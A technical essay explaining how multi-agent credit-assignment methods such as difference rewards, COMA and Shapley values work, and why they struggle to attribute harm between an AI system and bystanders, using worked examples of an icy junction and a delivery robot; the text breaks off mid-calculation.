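# Why team credit-assignment methods fail to attribute harm between an AI and the people around it

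## How difference rewards, COMA and Shapley values divide credit in a team

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. It is an old problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, because the team often earns a single shared score. Three well-known solutions compare what happened with a hypothetical alternative. A difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had taken some standard action instead. COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients), a training method from 2017, compares an agent's action with that agent's average action. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined the group.

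Engineers use these methods to train teams whose members all pursue one goal. Because the arithmetic doesn't refer to training, it looks as if an investigator could also use it to determine how much of a harm was due to an AI system when the system and the people around it caused the harm together. These people are bystanders who share the AI's surroundings but are not part of its team and had no part in its training. Whether the calculations still work in this case depends on their inputs.

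### One score for the whole team

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced COMA, models the problem as a game. At each step the environment is in some state s, every agent picks an action based on what it can observe, and the team receives a single shared reward, r(s, u), where u is the list of all the agents' actions. This reward measures how well the team did, but not whether a particular agent helped. Because the other agents are experimenting too, an agent may see a high reward after a poor move or a low one after a good move, and the problem grows with the size of the team. Designers can sometimes write a separate reward for each agent, but Foerster and colleagues note that such rewards often fail to encourage an agent to make sacrifices for the group.

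Rewarding every agent with the team's score is a crude way of dividing credit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Shapley Q-value* that it is equivalent to giving each of n agents 1/n of the total. An agent that did most of the work gets the same credit as one that did nothing.

### A crash at an icy junction

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in the snow. Here, the first vehicle is an AI car and the second has a human driver, but the probabilities are the paper's. Each vehicle can brake or drive on. If it brakes, it may still fail to stop on the ice, with probability 0.2 for the AI car and 0.6 for the human's car. They crash if neither stops.

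| AI car | Human driver | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | 1 |
| drives on | brakes | 0.6 |
| brakes | drives on | 0.2 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 |

The last figure is 0.2 × 0.6, the chance that both cars skid. If a crash counts as a harm of 1, the risks in the table are also the expected harms. The training literature measures reward, where more is better, but all values at the junction measure harm. A larger share therefore means more blame, and a negative number means the agent made things safer than in the comparison case.

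Suppose that neither driver braked. The crash was certain. How much of it was due to the AI?

### Difference rewards

Write R(s, u) for the joint result, u₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ for a default action, the one that takes the place of agent i's real action in the comparison. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = R(s, u) − R(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

The second term does not depend on what agent i actually did, so any change in i's action that improves its difference reward, Dᵢ, improves the team's result by the same amount.

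The idea goes back to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. Their 1999 *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early form of it, which compares the actual state of the world with a state in which one agent is "clamped". They found that this comparison gave agents a clearer signal than the team's score because it depended much less on the number of other agents.

At the junction, the natural default action is to brake. If the AI had braked and the human had still driven on, the risk would have been 0.2, so the AI's difference reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the human had braked and the AI had still driven on, the risk would have been 0.6, so the human's is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These add up to 1.2, although there was only 1 unit of harm. Some of the harm is counted twice because each calculation takes the other driver's recklessness as given and attributes all the harm from the combination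 to the driver being assessed.

The formula does not specify the default action, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes choosing one as a known difficulty. At the junction, this choice determines the score each action gets. If the default is "drive on", an AI that drove on gets 1 − 1 = 0, and an AI that braked would have got 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the default is "brake", the same two actions get 0.8 and 0. The gap between them is 0.8 in both cases, and only the zero point changes. A learning agent needs only the gap, which shows which action is better and by how much. Someone apportioning blame also needs the zero point, and has to defend it on grounds from outside the method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the general point that a different reference action defines a different quantity, and warns against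 calling them all "credit".

### COMA

COMA was designed to avoid both the default action and the need to rerun the environment. Computing R(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)) normally requires an engineer to return the environment to state s and run it forward once for each agent, with that agent's action changed. Foerster and colleagues worked with StarCraft, a war game whose random dynamics no simple simulator reproduces, and they could not rewind it in this way.

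COMA uses a central critic instead. This is a learned function, Q(s, u), that predicts the team's return (its total future reward) from the full state and everyone's actions. The credit of agent i is its advantage:

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ | τᵢ) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)).

The sum runs over all the actions u′ᵢ that agent i could have taken and weights each one by πᵢ(u′ᵢ | τᵢ), the probability that the agent's policy assigns to it given the agent's observed history τᵢ. Everyone else's actions stay fixed. The second term, which Foerster and colleagues call the counterfactual baseline, is the expected return from the agent's average behaviour in that situation, so no engineer has to choose a default action. Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed a credit of the same form, called "aristocrat utility". COMA added an efficient way to compute it, in which one pass through the network gives Q for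 every action available to an agent.

In the junction example, suppose Q is the crash risk and the AI's policy is to brake half the time. With the human driving on, the baseline is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The AI drove on, so its advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Its advantage would have been 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if it had braked, so the gap between the two actions is again 0.8.

The baseline is now the agent's own average behavior, which gives odd results if the advantage is read as blame. If the AI's policy brakes with probability p, its advantage from driving on is 0.8p. A car that brakes nine times in ten gets 0.72 when it fails to brake, while a car that never brakes gets 0, so a more reckless policy gets a lower score for the same action. This does no harm in training and even helps. Foerster and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected direction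 of learning. The corrections also shrink as the policy settles on one action, which they give as a reason for COMA's steadier training. But because the advantage always averages to zero over each agent's possible actions, it cannot also be a division of the harm.

COMA was tested on small StarCraft battles. Each unit ran its own policy and could see only as far as its weapons could fire. All the units on a team shared one reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for victory. On a map with five marines a side, COMA teams won 81% of their battles on average, against 71% for teams that had a central critic but an ordinary baseline. On the hardest map the figures were 47% and 39%, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls COMA very influential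 but adds that newer methods tend to beat it and that few people use it now. Its way of framing credit, which varies one agent's action and holds all the others fixed, is still used.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards count part of the harm twice because they evaluate each agent as if it were the last to join an otherwise complete group. The Shapley value removes this dependence on position by averaging over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent i's share is the average change in the group's value when i joins.

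The calculation needs a coalition value v(S) for every subset S of the agents. In a cooperative game v(S) is what the members of S can earn together. For harm it is the harm to expect when only the members of S keep their real behaviour. With n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two agents both weights are ½. With three, the weight is ⅓ for arriving first, ⅙ for following each one of the other two, and ⅓ for arriving last.

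At the junction, {AI} means that the AI does what it really did, which was to drive on, while the human does something else. What else? Mu and Najib let everyone outside the coalition act so as to make the crash as unlikely as possible, which here means braking; other conventions exist and give other shares. The four coalition values are then the four rows of the table:

- v({AI, human}) = 1
- v({AI}) = 0.6
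- v({human}) = 0.2
- v(∅) = 0.12

If the AI joins first, it raises the expected harm from 0.12 to 0.6, and if it joins second, from 0.2 to 1. Its share is ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.64. The human's share is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the harm. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both drivers had braked, and it is attributed to the ice.

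In the same example, the difference rewards go wrong by counting part of the risk twice. The AI's driving on adds 0.48 to the unavoidable risk by itself, and the human's adds 0.08. A further 0.32 arises only because both drove on. The Shapley value splits this joint part equally, giving the AI 0.64 and the human 0.24, which sum to 0.88. The difference rewards assign all of the joint part to each driver, giving 0.8 and 0.4. These sum to 1.2, which is 0.32 too much because the joint part is counted twice.

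The AI carries more than twice the human's share, even though both did the same thing, because braking would probably have stopped the AI's car but probably not the human's. More was therefore lost when the AI failed to brake. With perfect brakes on the human's car and the AI's unchanged, the human's share is 0.6 and the AI's is 0.4. Mu and Najib regard this as the intuitive result, but they say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

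Four axioms lie behind the Shapley value's reputation for fairness, and no other rule satisfies all of them.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount there is to divide, v of the full group minus v of the empty one. At the junction that is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.
- Symmetry: two agents who make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares. If both cars failed to stop with probability 0.2, each driver would bear 0.48.
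- Null player: an agent who makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing. A car parked well away from the junction is an example.
- Additivity: if the value to be divided is the sum of two others, such as the cost of injuries and the cost of repairs, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

With braking as the default, the difference reward also satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. It fails only efficiency, which requires the agents' shares to add up to the total. This hardly matters for training, where the signals don't need to add up to anything, but it matters for apportioning a harm, where the main purpose is to divide the whole harm into shares.

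Additivity applies to values that add, and the probabilities of two events need not add in the required way when outsiders choose their best response to each event separately. Mu and Najib give the counterexample of an outcome combined with its opposite. "Either a crash or no crash" is certain whatever anyone does, so nobody bears any share of it, even though the AI's share of the crash alone is 0.64. They also argue that shares for a combined outcome can never exceed the sum of the separate shares, but their proof assumes that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima, when it is actually at least that sum. An investigator dealing with two kinds of harm should compute shares for their total cost, not for the event that at least one of them occurs.

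Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a value for every possible coalition of agents. Two agents need four values, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Wang and colleagues avoided calculating them all by training a network to predict marginal contributions directly and averaging over a random sample of coalitions.

### Shapley credit in teams of language models

Researchers still use Shapley values. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, use them to train simulated robots. They divide half of the team's reward equally and the other half by Shapley value, so that a bad estimate doesn't leave any agent without reward for long. Most of the new interest comes from developers who use several language models on one task and want to know which of them deserve credit for the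 result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the Shapley value the canonical starting point for such questions. The field is still small. Zhang counted 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models up to July 2026, and only four of them dealt with several agents.

These systems differ mainly in how they obtain the coalition values. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying a recorded run up to the first message from an agent outside the coalition. From there, the agents in the coalition write new messages, while the absent agent produces only a baseline output, which can be empty. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. It uses Shapley shares only for successful runs. A failed run scores zero and leaves no reward to divide, so the proposed method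 looks for the first error instead. Calculating Shapley shares for a failure requires treating the harm itself as the quantity to be divided, as in the junction example.

*Semantic Cooperative Games* objects that rerunning altered versions of a large-language-model system is expensive and unstable. To reduce reruns, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a Shapley-based method called SHARP for a planner model that hands out subtasks to worker models. In practice, SHARP removes one worker from the recorded run, leaves everything else in place and credits that worker with the change in the final score. Although it is Shapley-based, this makes it a difference reward, with the same double counting. SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for the strongest rival, which gave every agent the same reward. SHARP also rewards valid tool use, so the credit rule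 may not account for the whole gain.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the division of credit matters. The study trained groups of small language models to find contradictory pairs in a shared collection of documents and scored each group on the pooled list of its members' claims. A coalition's value was the score of its own members' claims, so calculating it required no reruns. Members who report the same true finding split the credit for it, while a member who makes a false claim bears the whole penalty. Before training, 33.3% of the claims from a group of four were correct. Training on the plain team reward lowered that to 15.3%, because the models learned to report more pairs. Training with Shapley credit instead raised it to 58.4%.

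### Five assumptions behind the sums

Each of these results, like each sum at the junction, rests on conditions that a simulated team meets almost automatically.

All the agents share one reward. The junction calculations used a single number for the crash and assumed both drivers wanted to keep it low. In a simulated team, the agents share a reward because the designers write it and give it to everyone, and Amato makes the shared reward part of the definition of a cooperative problem. Even Mu and Najib's two vehicles each have another goal, reaching their destination quickly, and the figures above left out travel time.

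Calculating the Shapley shares requires a value for every coalition, including "the AI acts as it did and the human does not", which never occurred. Simulated agents are software, so an engineer can switch one off, or replace it with a baseline policy, and measure what the others achieve. If the result is a pooled list, as in the work of He and colleagues, the engineer can just delete some entries and score the list again.

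The other agents' actions stay fixed while one agent's action changes. The AI's 0.8 came from comparing two worlds, and the human drove on in both. Holding actions fixed is exact within a single step of a simulation, because all agents choose at the same moment and none can respond to another's choice. COMA fixes the others' actions only for that step, and its critic's prediction accounts for what they do afterwards under their current policies. The assumption is less realistic in longer comparisons. SHARP keeps the other agents and their interactions after removing one, and a shortened list of claims contains what the remaining members reported when the missing member was present.

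Whoever calculates the credit knows what everyone did. All three calculations started from the record "neither braked", and a different record would have led to a different row of the table. Simulators routinely log every action of every agent, and COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as part of its input.

Calculating the AI's COMA advantage required a prediction of the harm for each combination of actions and the probability that the AI would brake. COMA learns the predictions from the whole team's experience during training and takes the probabilities from the policies it is training. Foerster and colleagues justify this by pointing out that learning often takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where extra information about the state is available and agents can communicate freely. The critic is needed only during learning. Afterward, each agent acts on its own observations,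 and the team no longer needs a central view of who did what.

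## Harm when people do not share the AI's reward

Both drivers at the junction wanted to avoid a crash, so a single number could describe what was at stake for them. Bystanders often share no such aim with an AI. An investigator who wants to use a team method must then invent a team reward, usually by adding up everyone's gains and losses. That total can be high even when one person is worse off.

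### Blame as inefficiency

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, turned the credit methods into ways of assigning blame. They start from J(π), the total reward a team can expect when its members follow the joint policy π, with later rewards discounted. If π* is the best joint policy and πᵇ is the one the team actually followed, the total blame is

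Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ).

Every subset S of the agents also has a gap, Δ(S), which is how much its members could have raised the team's return by switching to their best policies while everyone else kept theirs. The Shapley version uses these gaps in place of the coalition values.

If a crash is the only cost at the junction, Δ equals the avoidable risk, 0.88, and the Shapley shares are still 0.64 for the AI and 0.24 for the human.

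Triantafyllou and colleagues designed this method for cooperative teams, in which a shortfall is a loss to everyone, and they call Δ the system's inefficiency. Inefficiency is different from harm, because a team that misses a chance to do better is inefficient even if nobody ends up worse off, and a perfectly efficient team can still harm one person.

Another junction example in their appendix involves two drivers who both want to avoid a crash. One runs a stop sign but could not have prevented the collision by doing anything else. The other is driving legally but would probably have avoided the collision by breaking the speed limit. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that, judged only by outcomes, the law-abiding driver deserves more of the blame. This result is hard to defend even when both drivers share a goal, and harder when the person never accepted the goal.

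### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot stops in a corridor to unload, which raises its reward by 5. Person A has to take a detour and is worse off by 2. Person B gets a parcel sooner and is better off by 1.

| | Robot | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor left clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| robot blocks corridor | +5 | −2 | +1 | +4 |

The table lists gains, so the summed harm from blocking is −4. With "stay out" as the default action, the robot's difference reward is −4, or a credit of 4. Its Shapley share is also −4, because A and B took no action that changed the total and so count as null players. If the robot's policy is to block the corridor half the time, its COMA advantage is −4 − (−2) = −2. All three methods credit the robot with making things better. They divide a total among those who acted but do not record who bore the loss.

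The inefficiency measure gives the same result, since blocking the corridor produces the highest total and Δ is 0. Suppose A could also have held a door open, which would have lowered A's reward by another 1 and raised the robot's by another 3. The best total is then 6, the actual total is still 4, and Δ is 2. Only A could have raised the total to 6, so the Shapley value assigns A all the blame, a value of 2, for not helping the robot, even though A had already lost 2 because of it.

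### How much each person counts

A plain sum gives every reward equal weight, and changing the weights can change its sign. If A's loss has weight w, the total is 5 + 1 − 2w, which is negative only when w is greater than 3. The robot's own reward matters even more, because without it A and B together are worse off by 1. The robot's designers chose that reward for training, and it may not measure anyone's welfare. Yet if A and B are weighted equally at 1, any weight above one fifth on the robot's reward makes the total positive.

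The units are also arbitrary. Multiplying all of A's values by four leaves A's preferences unchanged but changes the total from +4 to −2. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm* that a plain sum treats a harm of 1 to one person as equal to a harm of 1 to anyone else.

They add that even if harms to different people were measured in comparable units, total harm would not be enough to compare policies. If two policies each did 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, most people would object more strongly to the one that harmed only members of a poor minority than to the one that harmed people chosen by chance. People also tend to object more to a policy that is certain to harm one particular person than to one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, although the expected total harm is equal.

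Beckers and colleagues suggest summing the harms and then adding a penalty, α, if the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a margin, β. The groups must be named in advance, and a group can be a single person. In the corridor, A's harm of 2 is 1 above the average for A and B, so the penalty applies if β is below 1. Someone has to choose α, β and the groups, but others can at least inspect these choices.

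### Measuring harm person by person

An alternative is to work out each person's harm separately before adding anything up. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened had the agent taken a default action, ā. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

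Here U is the person's own utility, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is its probability given what actually happened. The maximum prevents the person's gains in some cases from offsetting their losses in others. A matching formula gives the benefit, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the change in expected utility.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, so a score based on survival rates the treatments equally. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it, while half of those killed by treatment 2 would have lived. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

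In the corridor, with "stay out" as the default, A's harm is 2 and B's is 0, however much the robot gains. To choose actions, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, so each unit of harm needs more than 1 + λ units of benefit to justify it. If we apply their rule for one person to the whole corridor, the robot should stay out when λ is greater than 2. This is the same threefold weight as before, but it applies to anyone who loses, so the rule does not have to single out A.

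Separating harm from benefit can change real decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Lowering the dose from the one that gave the greatest average improvement cut the expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%.

They also prove that, under mild conditions on a person's utility, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, including any team reward, will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have served the person at least as well with less harm. Giving A's loss a larger weight does not avoid the problem, because the reweighted sum still depends only on actions and outcomes.

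Measuring harm this way requires a causal model to determine what would have happened otherwise. Without one, outcome statistics give only an upper bound on the harm, which is the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it, whichever is lower. This bound never understates the harm, but it is 0.2 for both treatments and so no longer distinguishes them.

### Which baseline?

The person-by-person method also needs a default action, and Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing one. They argue that a doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passer-by who does nothing only fails to help. Neither acts, so the difference comes from what each is expected to do.

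*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a default utility instead. An action harms a person if it leaves the person below this level and caused that outcome rather than a better one. The companion papers illustrate the choice with tipping. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip falls below what waiters there can expect, but in much of Europe the same waiter doesn't. The amount of harm is

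max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where d is the default utility, u(o) is the person's actual utility and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts.

For A, a clear corridor has utility 0 and the detour −2. If A can expect a clear corridor, A's default d is 0 and the harm is 2. If everyone knows that deliveries block the corridor at that hour, d is −2 and there is no harm. If B was entitled to the parcel by then, B's default is 1, and a robot that stayed out would harm B by 1. If A could also expect a clear corridor, either choice would harm someone, but a method that uses "stay out" as the default action would miss the harm to B. Beckers and colleagues make the same objection in the medical case, where taking no treatment as the default implies that a hospital does no harm by refusing to treat anyone.

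The two accounts also treat causes differently. Suppose a cleaning trolley was about to block the corridor and stopped only because the robot was already there. A would have had to take the detour either way, so the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0. Beckers and colleagues allow an investigator to hold fixed the fact that the trolley never blocked the corridor, which gives a harm of 2. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer from a more general formula that counts only certain causal paths, but the investigator has to pick them.

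Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can freely choose the paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with an example in which an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies whatever the officer does, but Beckers and colleagues' definition finds that the officer harmed him, because it permits holding fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot. An investigator's finding can therefore depend as much on the choice of definition as on the facts.

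People can also disagree about which actions the AI might have taken. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers two options, the fence or a worse crash, and can argue that the harm was justified. Bob adds a third option, an immediate alert, and believes he would then have escaped unhurt. The definition of harm does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options to consider and how well Bob drives.

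A designer who doesn't want to trade harm against benefit can set a limit on harm instead. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for systems that help human experts make predictions. Harm can occur only when the expert would have been right without the system, and the method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a bound the user chooses. A bound on the average can still allow larger harms in individual cases. If the robot blocks A's way on one trip in ten, A's average harm is 0.2 per trip, which a bound of 0.5 would allow.

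### Adding other people's welfare to the AI's objective

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from the other end and change what the AI is trained to do. In their basic version the AI finishes its task before anyone else acts. Its reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where the second term applies only if s′ is a final state. The AI's original reward is r₁, and γ is the discount factor. Each V is a value function, which gives the future reward that someone else can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability the AI assigns to it. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the AI's own reward and other people's welfare count. Another version gives each person a separate coefficient, and a third handles people who act at the same time as the AI by adding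 their expected rewards at every step.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the simultaneous version in a small grid world. Two agents each had to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. The first agent learned its behaviour, while the second followed a fixed script. With α₁ set to 1, the outcome depended on the second agent's coefficient as follows (these are rewards, so higher is better):

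| Coefficient for second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest coefficients, the first agent left with the key and the second could never finish. If the first agent returned the key, it lost 1 unit and spared the second a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which moved 8 units from the first agent to the second and left the total unchanged.

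The corridor is a harder test because the robot gains more than A loses. With every coefficient at 1, the simultaneous version gives 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, and the robot blocks the corridor. It stays out only if A's coefficient is above 3. In this form the method is a weighted sum, so it has the same weighting problem.

A more cautious version penalises the AI for leaving others worse off than they were in the initial state, but gives it no credit for making them better off. With separate coefficients for A and B, B's gain no longer counts, and the robot stays out if A's coefficient is above 2.5. Because the initial state is now the baseline, a robot that starts the day parked across the corridor gains nothing by moving out of the way, since A's starting position already includes the detour.

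Raising one person's coefficient can also leave someone else worse off. In another of the paper's examples, the shortest route to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. If the owner's coefficient is 0, the AI crosses the garden. If it is 1, the AI walks around. If it is 10, the AI pays 50 to build a fence, which protects the garden but forces a third agent to take the long way too.

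To use the method, a designer must supply a probability distribution over other people's value functions or rewards. The simultaneous version also assumes that their policies are fixed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain a realistic distribution, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also describe an earlier method, empathic Q-learning, which estimates another agent's welfare as the reward the AI would get in that agent's place. This needs less information, but it works only if the AI and the other agent value at least some of the same things. For example, a robot with no appointments to keep would assign little harm to A's detour.

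### When a summed reward is justified

A regulator or a building manager may still have good reason to adopt a social objective that no individual shares. Rules about traffic, noise and deliveries burden some people for the sake of others. Triantafyllou and colleagues defend judging by outcomes because it gives clear, practical guidance wherever someone can estimate what would have happened otherwise. They want it to complement judgments based on rules and duties, not replace them. If the manager has openly decided that quick deliveries are worth short detours, +4 is a sensible basis for deciding whether the robot should block the corridor. If the building's rules also require people to hold doors for the robot, it makes sense to blame A for not doing so. But A's duty then comes from the rules, and the calculation only measures how much worse the breach made the outcome.

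A social objective also needs limits. Beckers and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Adding up utilities favours the killing. But if each person's default is their current state of health, killing the passer-by harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

Even when the sum is a fair guide to what the robot should do, it cannot show what anyone owes A. If the figures are in money, the robot's operator could pay A 2 and still be 3 better off, and the delivery would leave nobody worse off. Arranging that payment requires a separate record of A's loss.

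## What a group's value means when outsiders pursue their own aims

Even if everyone agrees that the crash is the only harm that matters at the junction, an investigator who wants Shapley shares must still decide what a driver outside the coalition does. Human drivers have their own aims, and the Shapley formula contains no rule for predicting what they will do.

### One crash, several answers

Neither driver braked, so the coalition of both has a value of 1 under any convention about what absent parties do. The other three values depend on the convention.

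Mu and Najib assume that outsiders act to make the crash as unlikely as possible, which gives shares of 0.64 for the AI and 0.24 for the human. They defend this rule on the principle that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have acted in a way that might have prevented it. The rule therefore compares people with the best they could have done, which is a demanding standard for a bystander who never agreed to put avoiding this harm above everything else.

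If an investigator leaves the absent drivers' behaviour as it was, because that behaviour is on record, both drivers drive on in every coalition. Every coalition then has a value of 1, so neither driver changes the value by joining, and both get a share of 0.

A third convention treats the two parties differently. The AI is a machine with a sensible default action, so when absent it brakes. The human, when absent, follows self-interest. Say that driving on saves the human time worth 2 and that a crash costs the human 10. If the AI brakes, driving on raises the crash risk from 0.12 to 0.2. The expected cost is 0.8, which is less than 2, so the human drives on. If the AI drives on, the human's driving on raises the risk from 0.6 to 1, at an expected cost of 4, so the human brakes. The coalition values are

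- v({AI, human}) = 1
- v({AI}) = 0.6
- v({human}) = 0.2
- v(∅) = 0.2

The AI's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.2) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.60, and the human's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.2) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20.

Under this convention, 0.2 of the risk goes unattributed instead of 0.12. The extra 0.08 comes from the human driving on while the AI brakes. This risk is avoidable under Mu and Najib's rule, but here it is part of the background because a self-interested driver would have added it anyway. Both parties' shares therefore fall by 0.04. The convention gives a more realistic picture of what would have happened otherwise, but it oddly reduces people's blame because their selfishness was predictable. The shares would change if the preferences were different.

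### What recent tools assume

Researchers who build attribution tools have to settle the same question. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a tool that explains the behaviour of groups of trained agents. Its Shapley option defines a coalition's value as the outcome when "only agents in coalition S are active". The other agents follow a baseline policy, such as acting at random, taking no action or using an older, weaker policy.

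These give very different results at the junction. If an absent driver brakes at random half the time, the shares are 0.36 and 0.16. "No action" is ambiguous for a moving car. If it means not touching the brake, absent drivers drive on and both shares are 0. If it means the car isn't there, every smaller coalition has a value of 0 because a crash requires both cars, so each driver bears 0.5.

| What an absent party does | v(∅) | v({AI}) | v({human}) | AI's share | Human's share |
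|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimises the risk | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| behaves as it really did | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI brakes, human follows self-interest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| brakes half the time | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| is not at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every row satisfies the Shapley axioms, which determine how to divide the harm once the coalition values are known but don't restrict where those values come from. Even the amount to be divided changes from row to row, because the shares add up to 1 − v(∅).

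Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) use a safe baseline in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulate an economy, a financial market and a social network, each populated with language models, and trace extreme events such as market instability to individual actions. They treat each agent's action at each step as a separate player. To value a coalition of actions, they rerun the simulation, keeping the coalition's actions and replacing all others with actions that experts have marked as safe. The safe action is to work and consume at a fixed rate of 0.8 in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing on the social network. They then measure risk as the excess over a run in which every action is safe. At the junction the safe action is to brake, so this method would give the same shares as Mu and Najib's.

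Their own results show that an action's safety depends on what everyone else does. To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. In the economy run by GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions cut the risk by 45%, compared with 27% for the best rival method. But in the economy run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three raised the risk by 32%, and replacing three actions at random raised it by 86%. Risk there is measured by the volatility of inflation, and the safe action, a standard amount of work and consumption, can apparently increase that volatility when everyone else behaves as before.

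For human bystanders, a safe baseline is what an expert thinks they should have done. This can be a reasonable basis for blame if a rule or duty supports it, such as an obligation to slow down on ice. If there is no such rule or duty, an investigator who wants to know how much the AI's conduct changed the outcome should predict what the bystander would have done and report how the shares change under different predictions.

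### When outsiders can coordinate

With more than one outsider, describing each person's behaviour separately may not be enough, because people acting together can do things they can't do alone. Game theorists handle this with games in partition function form, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963. An ordinary coalition value v(S) depends only on who is in S. A partition function gives a value v(S, P), where P is a division of all the agents into separate groups, including S. If v(S, P) changes when the outsiders regroup, the game has externalities.

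Suppose an AI delivery vehicle blocks a road. Two drivers arrive, both turn into the same narrow side street, and the jam causes a harm of 6. If they had coordinated, one would have waited and the harm would have been 2. If the road had been open, there would have been no harm.

As before, members of a coalition keep their real behaviour. Any coalition without the AI has a value of 0 because the road stays open. The AI and one driver have a value of 6 because the remaining driver has nobody to coordinate with. All three also have a value of 6, which is what really happened. Only v({AI}) is in doubt, because it is 6 if the two outsiders act separately and 2 if they act together.

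With three agents, the Shapley weights give the AI

⅓ × v({AI}) + ⅙ × 6 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 6.

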